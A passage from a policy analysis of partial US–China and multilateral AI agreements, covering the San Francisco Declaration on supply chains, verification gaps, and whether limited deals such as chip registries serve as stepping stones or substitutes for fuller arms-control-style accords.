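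In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains for AI. On 15 November 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers "sensitive technologies", including goods, software, materials and knowledge, and "critical infrastructure" such as ports, energy and communications. The signatories call protecting them a shared endeavour and promise to set up working groups.

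The declaration is broad but not strict. It sets no limits on chips or training and has no inspections or penalties. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, did not sign it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but says it is unclear how governments will pay for and monitor these commitments. Checking cargo might help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't show whether the signatories themselves were complying with the declaration.

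| Arrangement | Part of the chain | Are both rivals included? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | No particular part | Yes | None |
| Incident channel | Mostly deployment and use; possibly accidents during training | Yes | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | Military use | Yes | None announced |
| San Francisco Declaration | Materials, equipment, chips, software and infrastructure | No | None in the text |

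The two rivals currently have no agreement to limit an upstream part of the AI value chain. Their joint understanding on military AI covers its use, the part of the chain where inspections would reveal the most secrets. The declaration covers the parts that are easiest to monitor, but China is not a party to it.

### Stepping stone or substitute?

A partial agreement could make a fuller one more likely, most simply because officials get used to working together. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency happens. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts valued its working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

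Unlike talks alone, a chip registry would create some ability to monitor, even without a limit, because inspectors wouldn't later have to search for the chips it tracked. Inspectors would also gain experience, and each government would learn whether the other reported honestly. Fudan University's analysis calls chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", but it is referring to trade in chips, not inspections.

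A partial agreement could also replace a fuller one. The 1963 test ban removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and states didn't conclude a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996. The Shenzhen understanding may carry a similar risk, because leaders can present it as progress on military AI even though it creates no records or inspectors that a later agreement could use.

An agreement among suppliers that excludes China could also make a later deal harder. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. As that share rises, access to foreign chips gives China less reason to join an agreement or stay in one. The United States may therefore have more to offer China now than it will in a few years.

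However, the danger of losing a fuller agreement is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a full agreement would be worth 100 and has a 10 percent chance of happening, so its expected value is 10. A partial agreement worth 20 would be better even if it eliminated that chance. A partial agreement worth only 5 would still be better as long as the chance of a full one stayed above 5 percent. The objection to a partial agreement is much stronger if a full one is already likely, or if the partial one does harm, for instance by giving governments false confidence.

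A small agreement can also be designed to be easier to build on. It could expire after a few years unless the parties renewed it, which would force them to return to the subject. They could begin by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in one commercial data centre, much as the INF negotiators settled on one missile factory. Counting chips would not restrain either side, but both governments would find out how much the inspectors needed to see and what they learned beyond the number of chips.
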